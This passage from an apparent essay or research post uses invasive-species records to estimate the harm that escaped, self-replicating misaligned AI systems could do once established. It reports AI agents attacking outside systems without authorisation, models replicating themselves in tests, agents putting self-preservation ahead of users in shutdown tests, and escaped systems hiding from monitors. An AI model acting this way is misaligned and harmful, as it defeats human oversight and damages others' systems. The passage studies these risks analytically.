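Confusing the average damage per severe case with the average per established system can cause large errors. Suppose that 1,000 misaligned systems establish themselves, that ten of them do more than $1 billion of damage each, averaging $5 billion, and that the rest do none. Each established system then has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, and the average damage per established system is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Someone who multiplies that $50 million by 1% again gets $500,000, which is a hundred times too low. The same mistake is easy to make with the invasion data, because the mean cost of about $35 million per established species already counts the 97% without a recorded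 cost as zero.

### Establishment for an AI system

A single escaped copy of an AI system is more like a snake on a dock than an established species. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard population model to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through software tools. A population gains members when agents steal computing resources and start new agents, or recruit agents that are already running. It loses members when defenders shut them down or their resources run out. If the agents work independently, then:

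Growth per time step = κq − μ

Here q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, κ is the average number it adds when it succeeds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in each step. If each success adds two agents on average and 10% of agents are lost in each step, the population grows only if more than 5% of attempts succeed.

No AI system is known to have reached that point. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that full escape "remains hypothetical", although AI agents have already broken out of their own containment and into other people's systems. In the main example, from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

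Full escape may not be far off. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reports tests by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated themselves from start to finish, though the tests were simplified and some security steps had been removed. These tests are newer than the evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) that stops at systems from mid-2025. The review rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", based on only two studies with opposite results.

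All of this concerns the first part of the estimate. There are no AI data for the second and third parts because there are no established AI systems to observe, so it is tempting to use invasion records instead.

### How AI risk frameworks grade severity

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over five years. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, gives definitions for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

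| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The two costliest species in the list from Soto and colleagues, the domestic cat and the black rat, both fall in that gap.

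On average, the experts gave catastrophic harm from AI misalignment a 9% probability if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, and about 17% if they add none. These figures combine the chance that something goes wrong with the chance that the harm is catastrophic. If misaligned AI could do such harm only after establishing itself, the 17% figure would imply that the chance of catastrophe once it is established is at least 17%. If the chance of establishment were 50%, for instance, the chance of catastrophe after establishment would be 34% (17% divided by 50%). But a misaligned system could also do great damage while still under its operators' nominal control, so the chance after establishment could be lower than this calculation implies.

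The estimates also depend on where the threshold is set. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, partly because the threshold was as high as 800 million deaths.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades harm by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop once it has begun. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain at a high cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent outcomes such as human extinction. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion, taken from a US government threshold for national-level events.

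From 130 works they collected 40 scenarios, and estimated an economic cost for the 12 that were concrete enough. The costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and they convert each to a score:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the least costly scenario scores 71. The cat, with a recorded cost of $41.3 billion, would score 72, although that cost accumulated over six decades.

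Both scales use the same cost, so a brief disaster and a slow, lasting one would get identical scores if they cost the same. EICAT separates the two better because its top category covers only irreversible losses. The 12 scenarios also can't be used to estimate a probability. Four of them end in human extinction, but that reflects what writers chose to describe and, in part, that extinction is easier to price than a less clear-cut outcome.

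A third framework, from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), rates the severity of harm separately from its likelihood. Its six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and its likelihood scale uses tenfold steps. An assessor can therefore record that a system has a one in 100 chance of reaching a given level. Invasion shares would be easiest to enter in this format, if someone could say which level a local extinction corresponds to.

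### The argument from invasions to AI

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but an estimate that takes its severity term from invasion records needs four premises:

1. Established alien species are a fair reference class for established misaligned AI systems.
2. The recorded share of species that do severe harm is accurate.
3. The harm thresholds in ecology correspond to those that matter for AI.
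4. The heavy tail of invasion costs carries over to AI.

The second part of the risk estimate depends on the first three premises. The third part depends on the fourth premise and on whether species and AI systems are comparable at all.

### Design and correction

People design AI systems and retrain them when they misbehave, but no similar process kept the brown treesnake from doing harm on Guam. If training works, an AI system should be less harmful than an animal like the treesnake.

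Evidence suggests that correction works, at least in tests. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 15 models in situations where an agent could resist being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The agents put self-preservation ahead of their users' needs in 26.4% of episodes, but the rate ranged from 64% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has decreased across successive models, which it attributes to changes in training. But in the same assessment, which followed a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that checks before release had not revealed how serious the misalignment was.

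These improvements mostly lower the chance that a system establishes itself. Suppose training prevents 99 of every 100 escapes by making those systems safe. The system that still escapes is no less dangerous than it would have been without the training. Developers also can't retrain a copy running on a stolen server, though they can retrain their next model.

This reply goes too far if it assumes every escaped system is wholly hostile. An agent might break out to finish a task or earn a reward, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently did, and it might still have been trained not to hurt people. Design is therefore a reason to expect an established AI system to do somewhat less harm than an established species, but a much weaker reason than it first seems.

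### Capability and speed

More than half of established alien species are plants, which cannot plan, deceive or write software. An AI system that could establish itself against human resistance would have to be unusually capable, so an average taken mostly over plants may be a poor guide to how much harm it would do.

The invasion record contains some evidence on how capability affects harm. Vertebrates are about two and a half times as likely as plants to have a documented effect, and predators do about twice as much damage to native populations as competitors do. These differences are modest, but no alien species in the record is more intelligent than the people trying to control it. Humanity is the closest case to a newcomer that outwits everything around it, and Freitas-Groff's estimates for humans are far higher than those for invaders.

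Freitas-Groff suggests accounting for such differences by converting the base rate to odds and multiplying those odds by how much more (or less) likely the other arguments make the outcome.

| Adjustment to the odds | Starting from 0.6% | Starting from 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 10 | 0.06% | 1% |
| None | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Multiply by 10 | 6% | 51% |
| Multiply by 100 | 38% | 91% |

A reader who thinks AI's capability multiplies the odds of major harm by 100 and one who thinks good design divides them by ten will reach very different estimates, whichever share of severe invaders they start from. Starting from a base rate is still useful, because each reader has to state how different they think AI is from invasive species. But most of their disagreement is about the multiplier, and invasion records can't resolve it.

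An invader's damage often takes decades to peak, but an AI system could copy itself in minutes, so it might cause harm before anyone had time to respond. The recorded share of severe invaders, which misses delayed harm, would then be too low as a guide to AI harm. Defenders can use fast software too, though, so speed alone doesn't determine who has the advantage.

### Errors in the recorded share

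Both shares are minimums. The true ones are probably 10% to 30% for any harmful effect and below 2% for a local extinction.

An error of that size is tolerable here because it changes the answer by a factor of only about three. The choice between the two thresholds changes it by a factor of 16, and plausible adjustments for capability change it by more. A forecaster who accepted the other premises could use the wider ranges.

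The effect of human responses on the record is harder to allow for. Over the same centuries, people fought some invaders, ignored most and encouraged a few, so the 0.6% is the share that does severe harm given those mixed responses.

### Human countermeasures

People would presumably fight an escaped AI system much harder than they fight most weeds. Many countries spend nothing on managing invasions, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on computer security. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime and similar threats at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because much of cyberdefence consists of finding and patching weaknesses at least as soon as attackers do.

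Countermeasures can reduce all three parts of the estimate. A cloud provider that notices stolen credentials may stop a system from establishing. If the system has already established, removing it early may keep the harm below the threshold, and backups and spare equipment limit the damage after that. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected pragmatic precautions to roughly halve the probability of catastrophic misalignment, but they weren't asked how much of that reduction would come from stopping a system after it escaped.

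An escaped AI system might also react to efforts to stop it. The treesnake went largely unnoticed on Guam for decades without trying to hide, but a capable AI system could hide on purpose, imitate ordinary software or spread to places that nobody monitors. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Countermeasures probably justify a lower estimate for AI than the share of unopposed invaders that cause major harm, but no one knows how much lower, and the difference could be small for the most capable systems.

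### One ecosystem and all of humanity

The largest gap in the argument is between the threshold for major harm from an invasive species and the threshold for severe harm from AI. The third column of the table gives rough equivalents for the harms ecologists have counted.

| Harm done by an established species | Recorded share | Rough equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Any effect on nature or people | 9.5% | Any documented damage, such as a disrupted business |
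| Elimination of a native species from one area | 0.6% | Permanent loss of something in one place, such as a country's land records |
| Elimination of a species everywhere | 0.12% to 0.17% | Permanent loss of one thing worldwide, such as an entire industry |
| Elimination of humanity | None | Human extinction |

A forecaster who uses 9.5% as the chance of catastrophe is therefore applying the first row's figure to the last row. Even the 0.6% figure refers to the loss of any native species from some area, not of one particular species everywhere.

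The chance that a particular species will be wiped out is lower. In the groups that IUCN had fully assessed by 2016, 165 of 33,115 species, or 0.5%, had died out or survived only in captivity with alien species among the listed causes. That figure covers the effects of all alien species over centuries, rather than those of a single invader. Humans are also very different from most of the species that were lost, which tended to be confined to a single island or lake. With eight billion people living on every continent, humans are more like a widespread mainland species, and invaders have very rarely eliminated one of those.

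One could reply that a wide range protects a species only if the invader can't reach all of it. Rats had to cross each stretch of ocean separately, but a network connects most of the world's computers, and people everywhere rely on the same few suppliers of software, chips and cloud services. The whole world might be as vulnerable as a single island to a threat that spreads through the network. That seems right for damage to digital systems but is less clear for killing people, since an AI system would have to use the network to cause physical harm in places that have little to do with computers.

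Financial losses can be compared more directly than extinctions, but using them doesn't raise the share of severe invaders. On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, a financial loss of $100 billion or more is catastrophic. None of the 162 species listed by Soto and colleagues has a recorded cost that high, and the costliest would reach about $55 billion even with projected costs included.

### Whether the tail carries over

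Invasion costs are heavy-tailed partly because a species' impact is the product of its range, its abundance and the effect of each individual. AI harm might well be a similar product of how many machines a system controls, how important they are and what it does with them. Heavy tails also appear in harms that have little in common with invasions, such as the wars, famines and plagues that Steinhardt discusses. So if many AI systems ever established themselves, we could reasonably expect a few to do most of the damage.

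Estimates of the exponent α for invasion costs range from about 0.9 to 1.3, depending on how many species one includes, and there is no reason why AI should have the same value. The maximum harm from AI could also be far higher than from any invasive species, since Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at $550 trillion.

If harm follows a Pareto curve that starts at the $1.4 billion boundary, raising the ceiling from $41 billion, the recorded cost of cats, to $550 trillion increases the average harm from $3.9 billion to $5.9 billion when α is 1.3, and from $5.3 billion to $33 billion when α is 0.9. The average therefore depends on the ceiling and α, and invasion records can't supply either for AI. The records do support the general shape of the distribution, and they suggest that the median case would be a poor guide to the expected loss.

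### Ten systems or a hundred

Suppose, despite these objections, that the shares apply to AI. A low chance of severe harm per system can still add up if many systems establish themselves. If each has a chance p and they are independent, the formula for the forest borers applies, and the chance of at least one severe case among n systems is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Established systems | If p is 0.6% | If p is 9.5% |
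|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 6% | 63% |
| 100 | 45% | Nearly 100% |

If the share of severe cases is 9.5%, seven systems make at least one severe case more likely than not, compared with 116 systems if the share is 0.6%. Gaps in the record also matter, because the chance of at least one severe case among ten systems would be 97% if the true share were 30%, and 18% if it were 2%.

"Severe" means something different in each column. The 9.5% column gives the chance that at least one system has any documented effect, so the 63% is much less alarming than it looks. Neither column gives the chance of human extinction.

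### Copies that fail together

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI, because a hundred escaped systems might all be copies of one model, with the same flaws and aims. If one would do severe harm, the others probably would too.

The table assumes that each system has a 0.6% chance of doing severe harm and that copies behave identically.

| How the 100 systems are related | Chance of at least one severe case | Number of severe cases if it happens |
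|---|---|---|
| All independent | 45% | Usually one |
| Five groups of 20 copies | 3% | 20 for each group that fails |
| All copies of one system | 0.6% | 100 |

The expected number of severe cases is 0.6 in every row. Copying makes a severe outcome rarer but much larger, so it moves risk from the second part of the estimate to the third. If the harm from each case adds up, the expected harm is the same in all three rows. But a hundred simultaneous failures could overwhelm people who would have coped with them one at a time, in which case identical copies would be the most dangerous arrangement.

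The 0.6% is a share of species, each of which may have many populations. If an AI model corresponds to a species and its running copies to populations, the share applies once to the model, and the calculation for a hundred independent systems requires a hundred different models. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that they expect catastrophes from different AI risks to be correlated and that they didn't estimate the chance that at least one would happen.

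### Copies that cooperate

Copies that work together can also change the probability itself. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt to take over more computers as a search through many possible sequences of steps. Agents that share discoveries can search more deeply, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. The growth equation then has p(N), the success rate of a group of N agents, in place of q:

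Growth per time step = κp(N) − μ

Suppose each success adds half as many agents as the group already has, and a tenth of the agents disappear in each step. The group grows only if its success rate is above 20%. Suppose ten agents succeed 5% of the time, and each tenfold increase in group size cuts the failure rate by a fifth, so that it falls from 95% to 76% for a hundred agents. On average, ten agents would shrink by 7.5% per step, while a hundred would grow by 2%. The group would start to grow at about 60 agents, even though the agents in a larger group are no more capable individually.

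Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it is one reason why small founding populations often die out. For AI, it means a system could look harmless in a test of ten agents even though a hundred would spread. It could also help defenders, who wouldn't need to find every agent if they could reduce the number below the turning point. That would be an advantage over controlling invasive predators, which still do much of their damage at low numbers.

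Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy that isn't meant to give precise predictions. It holds the loss rate constant, for example, although larger groups may be easier to detect. Still, it shows why multiplying a fixed share by the number of systems could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

### The claim that no reference class exists

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. They think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. They specifically dismiss animal extinctions as a reference class, which they say have no bearing on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

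They accept that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one correct reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the upper-quartile estimate from AI experts in a 2022 tournament was 12%, while the lower-quartile estimate from expert forecasters was close to zero.

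They also argue that nobody can check who is right about rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

Freitas-Groff replies to such objections by treating a reference class as the start of a discussion. Even if two sides keep proposing rival classes, some will be more plausible than others, and everyone can see which classes a high or low estimate depends on.

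A further reply draws on the three-part estimate. Whether people develop superintelligent AI and lose control of it affects the chance of establishment, which nobody should try to estimate from invasions anyway. The share of severe invaders concerns only what newcomers do once they have settled. Biologists have also measured it over some 37,000 species, which is enough to detect a rate well below 1%. The main difficulty remains, because even though the share is measured fairly well, established species may bear little resemblance to AI, and a larger sample of plants and insects wouldn't change that.

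Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. The same limit seems sensible for the invasion share. A government would struggle to justify restricting AI on the grounds that 0.6% of alien species have caused local extinctions.

### Evidence that can't settle the estimate

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* reaches a similar conclusion from within Bayesian statistics. Bayes' rule says:

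New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how well two theories predicted the evidence. A theory that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and a theory that it never will may both predict several more years without a catastrophe. The ratio is then close to 1, so people who started with different odds keep them. They may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new model discovers many software flaws, one person may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and another that the discovery is a warning that will lead to better regulation. The essay therefore opposes single-number estimates of such risks.

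This argument is weaker for less extreme harm. Suppose ten AI systems had established themselves and none had done severe harm. The chance of that is 37% if the true rate is 9.5%, and 94% if it is 0.6%, so the evidence would favour the lower rate by about 2.6 to one. With enough cases, people who started with very different estimates would come to agree. There are no such cases yet, and the early evidence would be misleading if a system waited before acting.

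### Rivals that settle down

Another argument from ecology is that AI may be comparable to another species and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because rivals in nature usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves may keep other predators away. People mostly avoid jellyfish and rarely think about plankton. Fighting uses a lot of resources, especially against a desperate opponent, so a powerful AI system might do better to leave people alone. Greater capability would make it easier for AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to destroy humanity.

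The invasion record partly supports this, since most established species have caused no documented harm. But as with Boudry's parasites and predators, many of the peaceful pairs evolved together, and we can no longer count the pairs that ended in extinction. Alien species are a better test, and they include harmful invaders such as rats and cats.

Indifference can also be deadly. People clearing a rainforest seldom mean to harm the beetles in it. An AI system trying to acquire land, energy or computing power could harm people in the same way, without a fight that might deter it.

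The claim about capability is also doubtful. A more capable system may find it easier to cooperate with people, avoid them or destroy them, but the three needn't become easier to the same degree. Cooperation depends on people having something to offer, and a system that could do all human work would need less from them. The megafauna extinctions suggest that greater capability can shift the balance towards destruction.

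Even if most encounters end peacefully, the expected harm could still be high, because it depends mostly on the few that don't.
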